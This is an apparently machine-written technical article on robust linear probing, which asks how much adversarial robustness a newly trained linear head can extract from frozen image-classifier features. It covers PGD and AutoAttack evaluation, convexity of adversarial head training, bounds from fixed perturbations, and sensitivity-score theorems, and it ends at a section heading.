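# Robust linear probing: how much adversarial robustness a new last layer can extract from frozen features

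## Frozen backbones, linear heads and adversarial perturbations

Robust linear probing measures how much resistance to adversarial attack the internal features of a trained image classifier can support. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, replaces its final layer with a newly fitted linear one, and tests how often the new classifier is correct when an attacker can slightly alter every image. The method combines linear probing, a tool for studying what the layers of a network compute, with adversarial training, the standard way to make a network withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input.

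### A classifier in two parts

In most image classifiers, many layers of non-linear computation turn the image x into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that list into one score per class. The backbone is everything up to and including the second-to-last (penultimate) layer, and its output g(x) is the vector of penultimate features. The head is the final linear layer, a matrix W with one row per class. It produces the scores Wg(x), usually with a constant added for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, g(x) has 2,048 entries, so a head for 100 classes has about 205,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in the whole network.

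Ordinary training encourages this division of labour. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that the usual loss directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in feature space can divide them. They fitted separate linear classifiers, called probes, to the features at many depths of a network, without changing the network itself. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest block they measured. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the search for W cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A high error therefore points to a weakness in the features, provided the probe has not overfitted its training images.

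People also fit new heads to save computation. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of backbones that Meta trained on images without labels, and argues for keeping one such backbone frozen (its weights never updated) because a single pass through it can then serve many tasks. A linear head on the largest model classified 88.4% of ImageNet validation images correctly. Freezing also saves computation during training. *CanViT* (2026) computed the features once, stored them on disk, and trained its probes on them without running the backbone again. Freezing is useful scientifically as well, because any difference between two training methods then comes from the last layer alone, as *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) notes.

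All of these accuracies were measured without an attacker. The *DINOv3* evaluation includes "robustness" scores, but they are for corrupted images, sketches and unusually difficult photographs, which were not computed to fool the particular model being tested.

### Perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen so that the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of "small", under which the attacker may submit any valid image within distance ε of the original. This ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance metric.

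The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change independently by the same amount. The same budget appears in papers as 8, as 8/255 or as a decimal, such as 0.0314 in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020).

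The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 can change every value by just over 2/255, or a single value by half its range. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, far above that budget, so a robust accuracy means little unless its norm and budget are reported. The common budgets, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adopts from the public leaderboard RobustBench, are L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 for its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet.

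### Searching for the worst perturbation

Within the budget, the attacker wants the δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

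Here θ stands for all the network's weights, y is the correct label, α is the step size, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The gradient shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack takes a step of size α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues moved each value by 2 levels per step with a budget of 8, using 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test. PGD-20 means a 20-step attack.

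The gradient passes through both the head and the backbone, so a new head changes which perturbations are worst. An experimenter who trains a head against attacks therefore cannot compute the features once and reuse them, which ordinary probing allows.

PGD can also fail to find a perturbation that fools the model, even when one exists. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

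Croce and Hein were less reassured, partly because PGD can fail when a head's weights are large. Multiplying every weight in W by 1,000 changes no decision, since the highest score stays the highest. But it pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD needs that gradient to find an attack. The classifier then looks robust but is exactly as fragile as before. Croce and Hein demonstrated this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

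Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Applied to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, which is the right description because it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

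### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it returns. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats. The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained at the larger budgets with a single-step attack, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations this attack produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

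Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with a 7-step attack, reached 87.3% clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images it classified correctly) and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.01% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy for a conventionally trained network on the same dataset and budget. Standard networks typically lose essentially all their accuracy under a strong attack at this budget.

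Much stronger robust models exist now. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. But adversarial training still tends to lower clean accuracy. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at that budget average 87.49% clean accuracy, and those Bunzel could match to a conventionally trained network of the same or a related architecture lost 7.59 points on average. Training also takes longer, often by a factor of ten or more according to Shafahi and colleagues, because every update needs several extra passes to build the attack. If fitting a couple of hundred thousand new weights could make a standard backbone robust, it would take far less computation.

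### Useful features and robustly useful features

One account of adversarial examples makes that bargain look possible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. They call f ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

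$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation survives when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

The set Δ(x) contains the allowed perturbations of x, and the infimum is the lowest value they can produce. A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

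Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, which an attacker can reduce to 0.4, and another has a correlation of 0.9, which an attacker can reduce to −0.5. The second feature is the better predictor on clean images, but under attack it tends to indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training minimises the loss only on clean images, so it does not favour the first feature for being more robust.

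The classifier in this framework is a weighted vote over a set of features F:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\right).$$

For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take F to be the activations of the penultimate layer, so the features are the entries of g(x) and the weights are the head. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) observes that most later work follows this convention. The definitions, however, apply to any function of the image, including a weighted sum of several units.

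A linear head can extract a robust feature from units that are not robustly useful individually. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definitions, a useful non-robust feature can be a mix of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. Suppose one unit computes r + n, where r is robustly useful and n is uninformative but easy to manipulate, and a second unit computes n alone. Neither unit is robustly useful, but a head that subtracts the second from the first recovers r exactly. Testing the units one at a time would miss this, so the test should be applied to their best linear combination.

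### The question and the four-cell experiment

If a standard backbone already computes robustly useful features, but the original head puts too much weight on brittle ones, then a new head that gives the robust ones more weight should improve robustness. If no linear combination of the backbone's features is robustly useful, no linear head can help. Ilyas and colleagues used a training set filtered through a robust network to give evidence that ordinary image data contain robustly useful features, but a standard backbone may not compute them.

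Finding out requires two choices to vary separately. The backbone is either standard, trained on unperturbed data only, or robust, trained adversarially. The experimenter then trains the new head naturally, on features of unperturbed images, or adversarially. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, obtain the adversarial version from the min-max problem by dividing the parameters into a frozen part and a tunable part. When only the head is tunable, the objective becomes

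$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(Wg(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

In adversarial linear probing, the attack passes through the whole model, but training updates only W. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, call this "robust linear evaluation" and use "linear evaluation" for natural heads. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) calls the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained head the "adversarial linear separability" of the features.

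| Backbone | Head training | What high robust accuracy would show | What low robust accuracy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Natural | Standard features are robust enough for an ordinary head | Whether a different head would do better |
| Standard | Adversarial | The backbone holds robust information that its original head wasted | Whether the attack or the fitting went wrong; whether a non-linear head would succeed |
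| Robust | Natural | Robustness comes from the backbone, since the head never met an attack | Whether adversarial head training would bring out more |
| Robust | Adversarial | The procedure finds robustness where it exists | Whether the features suit the task at all |

The baseline is the standard backbone with a natural head, and its result is the easiest to overinterpret. Natural training chooses the head's weights for clean accuracy. With the two invented features above, the head will rely on the brittle one even though a robust one is available, so its failure under attack does not prove that every head fails. Real backbones also show a gap between natural and adversarial heads. For one backbone adversarially pretrained without labels, Qi and Shah list 40.27% robust accuracy with a natural head and 47.69% with an adversarial head.

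Training an adversarial head on a standard backbone is the most direct test of whether a new last layer can extract robustness from frozen features. The answer would be yes if the head's robust accuracy held up under attacks stronger than the ones used in training. Failure is harder to interpret, because training might have missed a robust head that exists. For any fixed perturbation, the cross-entropy loss is convex in W, and a maximum of convex functions is also convex, so with a perfect inner attack the search for the head would have no poor local minima. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so failure could still come from a weak inner attack.

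The robust backbone with an adversarial head is a positive control. If the same code, budget and attack produce a robust classifier on this backbone but not on a standard one, a bug or a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation for the failure. The robust backbone with a natural head measures inherited robustness, which comes from pretraining rather than from training on the new task.

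Every cell also needs its clean accuracy reported, because low robust accuracy can come from features that carry little information about the classes or from features that an attacker can change. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) makes this distinction by separating the usefulness of a feature set from its robustness. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since leaving the image unchanged is always an allowed perturbation. A robust backbone that transfers badly to a new dataset may therefore score poorly under attack only because its clean accuracy is low.

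Two papers together cover all four combinations of standard or robust backbone with natural or adversarial head. Shafahi and colleagues fitted natural heads to standard and robust convolutional backbones. Hua and colleagues fitted adversarial heads to standard and robust vision transformers, and natural heads to the robust ones. Their architectures, datasets and test attacks differ, so comparisons are safest within each paper.

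## The quantity a robust linear probe estimates

A robust linear probe yields the accuracy of one trained head under one attack. The experimenter usually wants to know something slightly different, namely the highest robust accuracy that any head could reach on the same frozen features. For a backbone g, a budget ε, and images and labels from a distribution D, this target is

$$A^*(g,\varepsilon)=\sup_W\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\arg\max_k\big(Wg(x+\delta)\big)_k=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\Big].$$

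The supremum (sup) is the highest value that heads can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The constant a head adds for each class has no separate symbol because it is the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. A\* depends on the backbone, the task and the budget, but not on how well the head is trained. Class information is robustly linearly decodable when some linear head can use it to classify an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, and A\* is the largest share of images for which a single head can do so.

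The reachable set of x contains every feature vector g(x+δ) that an attacker can produce with an allowed δ. A head is robust on x if it gives class y the highest score everywhere in that set. The region where a linear head scores y highest has flat boundaries and is convex, so a linear head that is correct on the reachable set is also correct on its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. If the hulls of two images with different labels overlap, no linear head is robust on both, because a point in the overlap would need two labels. Non-linear classifiers are guaranteed to fail on at least one of the images only if the reachable sets themselves share a point. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) uses such collisions to bound how robust any classifier on fixed features can be.

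### A two-feature example

Suppose a backbone has only two features, z₁ and z₂, and there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. On a clean image the features equal y·(1, 2), so z₁ separates the classes with a margin of 1 and z₂ with a margin of 2. The attacker can shift z₁ by up to 0.3 and z₂ by up to 3, independently. A head with weights (w₁, w₂) predicts the sign of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and its margin under the worst perturbation is

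$$m(w)=w_1+2w_2-0.3\,|w_1|-3\,|w_2|.$$

The head is robust if m(w) is positive. The table also gives the result for a stronger attacker, who can shift z₁ by 1.2 instead of 0.3.

| Head (w₁, w₂) | Clean margin | Worst margin, shifts (0.3, 3) | Worst margin, shifts (1.2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −1.3 | −2.2 |

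Against the weaker attacker, the head (1, 0) classifies every image correctly, so A\* is 100%. Any head with positive w₁ and w₂/w₁ between −0.14 and 0.7 also works. Natural training misses this range. Gradient descent on clean images, starting from zero weights, moves the head along (1, 2) because the updates from both classes point that way. This head has the largest clean margin in the table but the worst margin under attack, and it would score 0% here, although the same backbone supports 100% with a different head.

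Against the stronger attacker, z₁ contributes at most −0.2|w₁| to the worst margin and z₂ at most −|w₂|, so m(w) is negative for every non-zero head. The best option is then to add a large constant and always predict the same class, which is right on half the images at any budget. A\* therefore falls to chance, and more careful training cannot raise it.

If the backbone instead outputs the sum u = z₁ + z₂ and the difference v = z₂ − z₁, the weaker attacker can shift either feature by 3.3. The clean margins are 3 for u and 1 for v, so each feature fails on its own, with worst margins of −0.3 and −2.3. But the head (½, −½) computes (u − v)/2, which is z₁, and its worst margin is again 0.7. The attacker's large shift in z₂ moves u and v by the same amount, so it cancels in u − v. Someone who knew only that each feature can move by 3.3, and not that they move together, would calculate a worst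 margin of 1 − 3.3 = −2.3 for this perfectly robust head.

A\* is the same for g and Mg for any invertible matrix M, because Wg(x) = (WM⁻¹)(Mg(x)), so every classifier that a linear head can form on g is also available on Mg. Invertible linear mixing can therefore make every unit of a backbone look fragile without changing which classifiers a linear head can form. It can still make the head harder to find, because gradient descent and weight penalties depend on how the backbone scales and mixes its features.

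Scoring directions in feature space instead of single units has the same problem. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) takes the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and scores each one for each class by λ(β·u)². Here λ is the variance-like eigenvalue, u is the eigenvector and β is the existing head's weight vector for the class. The method then projects the head onto the highest-scoring directions. The paper justifies this with a lower bound on robustness that lets the attacker move the features equally far in all directions, and the score contains no information about where the attacker can actually move them. In the two-feature example, the clean features vary only along (1, 2), so keeping the single highest-scoring direction would turn the robust head (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, 2), which fails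 under attack.

### Why poor local minima cannot explain a failed probe

Real backbones have hundreds or thousands of features, so nobody can read the best head off a formula. The experimenter has to search for it by adversarial linear probing. Write F(W) for the quantity that this method minimises: the head's cross-entropy loss L under the worst allowed perturbation, averaged over images. To see why F has no poor local minima, take two heads W₁ and W₂ and a mixture λW₁ + (1−λ)W₂ with λ between 0 and 1. For every fixed δ, the scores are linear in W and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so

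$$L\big((\lambda W_1+(1-\lambda)W_2)\,g(x+\delta),y\big)\le\lambda L\big(W_1g(x+\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)L\big(W_2g(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Replacing each loss on the right by its own maximum over δ can only raise the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds when we take the maximum over δ on the left. The worst-case loss is therefore convex in W, and so is its average over images. This is true however non-linear the backbone is, because the backbone does not depend on W.

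The same argument appears in the literature on kernel machines, which are linear models on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) point out that adversarial training of such a model is convex, but that the inner search for the perturbation is non-concave and generally intractable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call the same kind of training "a challenging non-convex problem", but they also note that kernel machines are linear in their parameters and not in their input. The two papers therefore don't conflict, because the hard, non-convex part is the attack. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues' multiclass algorithm does search a non-convex set of parameters, but only because of how it approximates the inner maximum.

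An imperfect attack does less damage to the search than one might fear. Suppose that at the current head W the attack finds perturbations whose average loss is within η of the true maximum, and let G be the gradient of that loss with respect to W. The loss on these fixed perturbations is convex, so it lies above its tangent at W, and it never exceeds F. For every other head W′ this gives

$$F(W')\ge F(W)+\langle G,\,W'-W\rangle-\eta.$$

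If training stops where G is zero, no other head has a worst-case loss more than η below W's. So if a converged probe still has a high loss, either the features are poor or the attack was weak at W.

Training does not always converge, though. In the two-feature example, multiplying the head (1, 0) by ever larger constants pushes the worst-case loss towards zero without ever reaching it, so no finite minimum exists and training only moves slowly in the right direction. The growing weights also bring back the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found in PGD. A small penalty on the size of W gives the problem a single finite minimum but slightly changes the objective.

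The gap between loss and accuracy is more serious, because A\* counts correct images and F does not. For example, on 100 images, one head might be right on 99 with a worst-case margin of 10 and wrong on the last by 20, for an average loss of about 0.20. Another might be right on 95 with the same margin and wrong on five by 0.1, for an average loss of about 0.04. Minimising cross-entropy favours the second head, although its robust accuracy is four points lower.

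Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that convex losses have a general problem of this kind. A loss is calibrated if minimizing it at each input also minimizes the robust error there. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. When an input's two possible labels are almost equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, whose sign an attacker can flip. In their illustration, the best linear classifier under a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of points within the attacker's reach, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex ramp loss. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the negative result to convex losses that already take the worst case over perturbations, as F does.

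For most image benchmarks the practical effect is probably modest. Bao and colleagues also show that convex losses can be calibrated when labels are sufficiently unambiguous, and image labels are rarely ambiguous. But calibration concerns one input at a time, and a linear head uses the same weights for all inputs, so even with clean labels the head with the lowest worst-case loss may not be the most robust one. The probe's accuracy can therefore fall short of A\*, even though convexity rules out bad local minima as the cause.

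### What a fixed set of perturbations can prove

A trained head can show that a certain robust accuracy is possible, at least if the attack that tests it is strong enough. Showing that no head could do better requires a statement about all heads at once, and a simple inequality provides one. Choose a perturbation δᵢ for each image in advance, by any method, and keep it fixed. Then

$$\min_W\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(Wg(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\min_W\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(Wg(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

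For any head, the maximum on the right includes the loss at δᵢ, so the loss at δᵢ cannot exceed it. The left side is an ordinary probing problem, because the experimenter can attack some head once, store the perturbed features, and fit a new head to them without running the backbone again. If the new head has a high loss even though the perturbations were not chosen against it, every head has a robust loss at least as high on those images. Likewise, the best accuracy that any head achieves on the fixed perturbed images is an upper bound on the best robust accuracy.

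However, a high loss does not necessarily mean low accuracy. If the lower bound on the loss is strictly positive, no head is robust on all n images, since scaling up such a head would bring its loss towards zero. But some head could still be robust on 90% of the images and badly wrong on the rest.

The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the stronger attacker in the two-feature example shifts both features as far as possible against their class, so that images of class +1 end up at (−0.2, −1) and images of class −1 at (0.2, 1). A head such as (1, 1) misclassifies all of these images, but a fresh head of (−1, −1) classifies them all correctly with a margin of 1.2. Scaling up the fresh head brings the lower bound to zero, although no head is robust. The fresh head succeeds only because the attacker always moves images across the decision boundary, and it misclassifies every clean image.

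A smaller shift, of 1 in z₁ and 2 in z₂, works better for this purpose because it moves both classes to (0, 0). No head can separate the two classes there, so every head's average loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. This bound is tight, because a head with all weights at zero has a loss of exactly log 2 under any attack. The perturbations that best limit all heads erase the difference between the classes, and they are not the ones that do the most harm to a single head.

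In game-theoretic terms, fixing the set of perturbations makes the attacker move first. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) recommends that an attacker in this position randomise, because a predictable perturbation is easy to exploit. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that the duality gap is zero for two-class problems with arbitrary decision regions, which means that moving first does not disadvantage the attacker. Linear heads are a much smaller family, but F is convex. If g is also continuous and the attacker may commit to a probability distribution over perturbations for each image, the gap for the loss is zero by Sion's minimax theorem. The lower bound is then loose only if the experimenter has not found the best distribution. In practice one can collect many perturbations per image, average or maximise the loss over them, and add new ones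 whenever the fresh head fails under a new attack.

The bound is also loose when there are too few images. A linear head on 2,048 features can usually fit any labels on 2,000 feature vectors, however the attacker changed them. The lower bound is then zero for almost any backbone, so a useful bound needs many more images than features.

### Errors in opposite directions

Write Ŵ for the head that training produced, A(Ŵ) for its true robust accuracy, and Â(Ŵ) for its accuracy under the attack used in the test. On the same distribution of images,

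$$A(\hat W)\le A^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(\hat W)\le\hat A(\hat W).$$

The reported number Â(Ŵ) can lie on either side of A\*, because an imperfect head is less robust than the best head and a weak test attack overstates the robustness of the head being tested. Training and testing with the same weak attack can cause both errors. Strengthening the test attack corrects only the overstatement. Once the test is close to exact, the reported number is a lower bound on A\*, apart from sampling error. For an accuracy of 45% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

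Singh and colleagues changed only the head of each network, so their experiments contain examples of both errors. For a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with PGD, projecting the head raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 42.20% to 43.29%. For a conventionally trained ResNet-18, it raised PGD accuracy from 1.02% to 4.35%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.28% to 88.53%. On a stronger robust model, the same change raised AutoAttack accuracy from 59.53% to 60.72%. These gains are small, and the new heads were not trained against an attack, but the gains suggest that the original heads were not the best available.

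The opposite error was far larger. One of their networks, trained with the Carlini–Wagner attack loss, kept 40.01% accuracy under PGD perturbations computed against itself. Its accuracy fell to 3.92% under perturbations with the same budget computed against the version with the projected head, so the first test had overstated the network's robustness by at least 36 points. The projected version scored 42.56% under perturbations computed against itself, but this score may also be too high. The apparent gain of almost 39 points from the new head is therefore unreliable until a stronger attack has failed against the projected version.

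### The sensitivity score and the size of the head

Training and attacking a head for every new task is expensive, so a measure of the backbone alone would be convenient. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, propose the adversarial sensitivity score,

$$S(g,\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\big\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\big\|_2 .$$

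Nern and colleagues measure the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can move an image's features, averaged over images. This measure requires neither labels nor a head. They estimate it with PGD, maximising the squared displacement, and prove two theorems that connect it to the robustness of linear heads.

Their first theorem limits the gap between the expected worst-case loss and the expected clean loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores, and always lies between 0 and C₂. Then for n independently drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

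$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal L\;\le\;C_1\,\|W\|_*\,S(g,\varepsilon)+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

The size ‖W‖\* of the head depends on how one measures changes in the scores. For cross-entropy, Nern and colleagues use the largest change in any single score, which makes ‖W‖\* the length of the longest row of W. C₁ is then 2, because the correct score can fall while a wrong score rises by the same amount.

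The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the expected gap by the average gap on the sample plus the square-root term, which is about 0.014·C₂ for 10,000 images and 95% confidence. The condition on the loss then bounds the change in loss in terms of the change in scores. Finally, each score changes by the dot product of one row of W with the displacement of the features, which is at most the product of their lengths by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The Hoeffding step assumes that the head does not depend on the sample, so the theorem applies to held-out images and not to the images used to train the head. For the average gap on any given set of images, the bound holds without the square-root term.

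The factor ‖W‖\* is a reason to penalise large weights. When Nern and colleagues added such a penalty to a head that transferred a robust CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, the longest row shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the gap between clean and worst-case loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller loss gap is weak evidence of higher robust accuracy, because halving every weight and constant in a head also shrinks both quantities without changing any of its decisions, and a head of zeros has no gap.

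Ribeiro and colleagues derive a closely related role for the norm. They let the attacker move the features themselves by any vector of length up to r, and find that the worst squared error is exactly

$$\big(|y-f(x)|+r\,\|f\|\big)^2,$$

where f(x) is the prediction and ‖f‖ is the size of the linear model. Training against this attacker needs no inner search and resembles ordinary regression with a penalty on the weights. If r is at least as large as the displacement any allowed input perturbation can cause, this loss is also an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Both results replace the reachable set, whatever its shape, by a ball that contains it.

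The score also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing W by 10 gives the same classifier but a score ten times as large. A comparison of two backbones' scores must therefore account for how large their features are or how large a head they need. In an example from Nern and colleagues, the score separates networks only roughly. They trained small networks to predict the orientation of simple shapes in synthetic images, then fitted new heads for scale, orientation and position. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the score was 2.29 for the adversarially trained network, 23.80 for the standard one and 29.25 for one with random weights. The loss gaps, divided by the size of the head, were at most 0.10 on the adversarially trained network, 1.20 to 3.32 on the standard one and 1.84 to 2.43 on the random one. The last two ranges overlap, so the scores of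 those two networks could not be used to determine which had the more robust heads.

### A condition for single images, and its slack

The second theorem of Nern and colleagues concerns decisions instead of losses. Let y be the class that the head predicts for a clean image x, and let f(x) = Wg(x) be the scores. The prediction stays the same under every perturbation in the budget if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

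The right side is the normalised margin, which is the straight-line distance in feature space from g(x) to the nearest decision boundary. If the attacker cannot move the features that far, they cannot cross the boundary. In the proof, the lead of class y over class j changes by (W_y − W_j)·(g(x+δ) − g(x)), which Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Unlike the loss gap, this condition does not depend on the scale of W, since doubling all weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the margin.

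The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the two-feature example shows. Against the weaker attacker, the head (1, 0) has a normalised margin of 1. The largest displacement is √(0.3² + 3²) ≈ 3.015, about three times the margin, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet the head is robust with 0.7 to spare, because nearly all of that displacement is along z₂, which has zero weight in the head. The largest normalised margin of any head is √5 ≈ 2.24, still below 3.015, so the condition fails for every head even though the backbone's A\* is 100%.

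The slack comes partly from the choice of coordinates. Dividing z₂ by 100 is invertible, so it leaves the available classifiers unchanged, but it shrinks the displacement to about 0.3015. The head (1, 0) still has a normalised margin of 1, and the theorem now certifies it. Multiplying z₂ by a million instead gives an enormous sensitivity score, even though the backbone still supports a perfectly robust head. A low score together with a good margin implies robustness, but a high score, no matter how high, does not imply that every head is fragile, so it cannot settle whether a standard backbone holds robust information.

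The slack is also large on real backbones. Nern and colleagues fitted a natural linear head for CIFAR-10 on a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, and attacked it with PGD-20 at 8/255. The head had 70.9% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, but only 13.4% of the images met the theorem's condition, all of which withstood the attack. The theorem thus accounted for less than a third of the images that the head still classified correctly under attack. A repeat measurement in the paper's appendix gives 11.3% instead of 13.4%, with the same accuracies.

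Both figures are estimates and are probably too high. PGD may miss perturbations that fool the model, which would inflate the 42.2%. It may also miss the largest displacement of the features, so some images counted in the 13.4% may not meet the condition, and that figure is not a certificate. Nern and colleagues also found that 18.4% of images were still correct at twice the budget. They take this as a sign that most images meeting the condition lie further from the boundary than they need to. This is plausible, but the overall percentages do not show that the images meeting the condition are the ones that stayed correct at twice the budget.

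The bound on the loss is looser still. Nern and colleagues tested it on six combinations of two robust backbones and three datasets, dividing each measured loss gap by C₁‖W‖\* to compare it with the sensitivity score. The score was always larger, as the bound requires, by a factor of about 12 to 55. For CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the normalized gap was 0.08 and the score was 0.98. The score tended to rise and fall with the measured gap, and Nern and colleagues use it mainly to predict where robustness will transfer to a new dataset.

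An exact version of the condition is easy to write down. The head's prediction survives if, for every rival class j,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x)-g(x+\delta)\big)<f(x)_y-f(x)_j .$$

For the head (1, 0) in the example, this compares 0.3 with 1 and gives the right answer. Only the displacement towards a boundary counts, and its size depends on where the head's boundaries lie, so an attack on the backbone alone cannot measure it.

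## Training the head and attacking the whole model

The worst perturbations depend on the head, so the experimenter has to fit a head first and then attack the complete classifier. Small decisions at either stage can change the reported robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, even with the same backbone.

### Freezing the backbone and fixing the attacker's input

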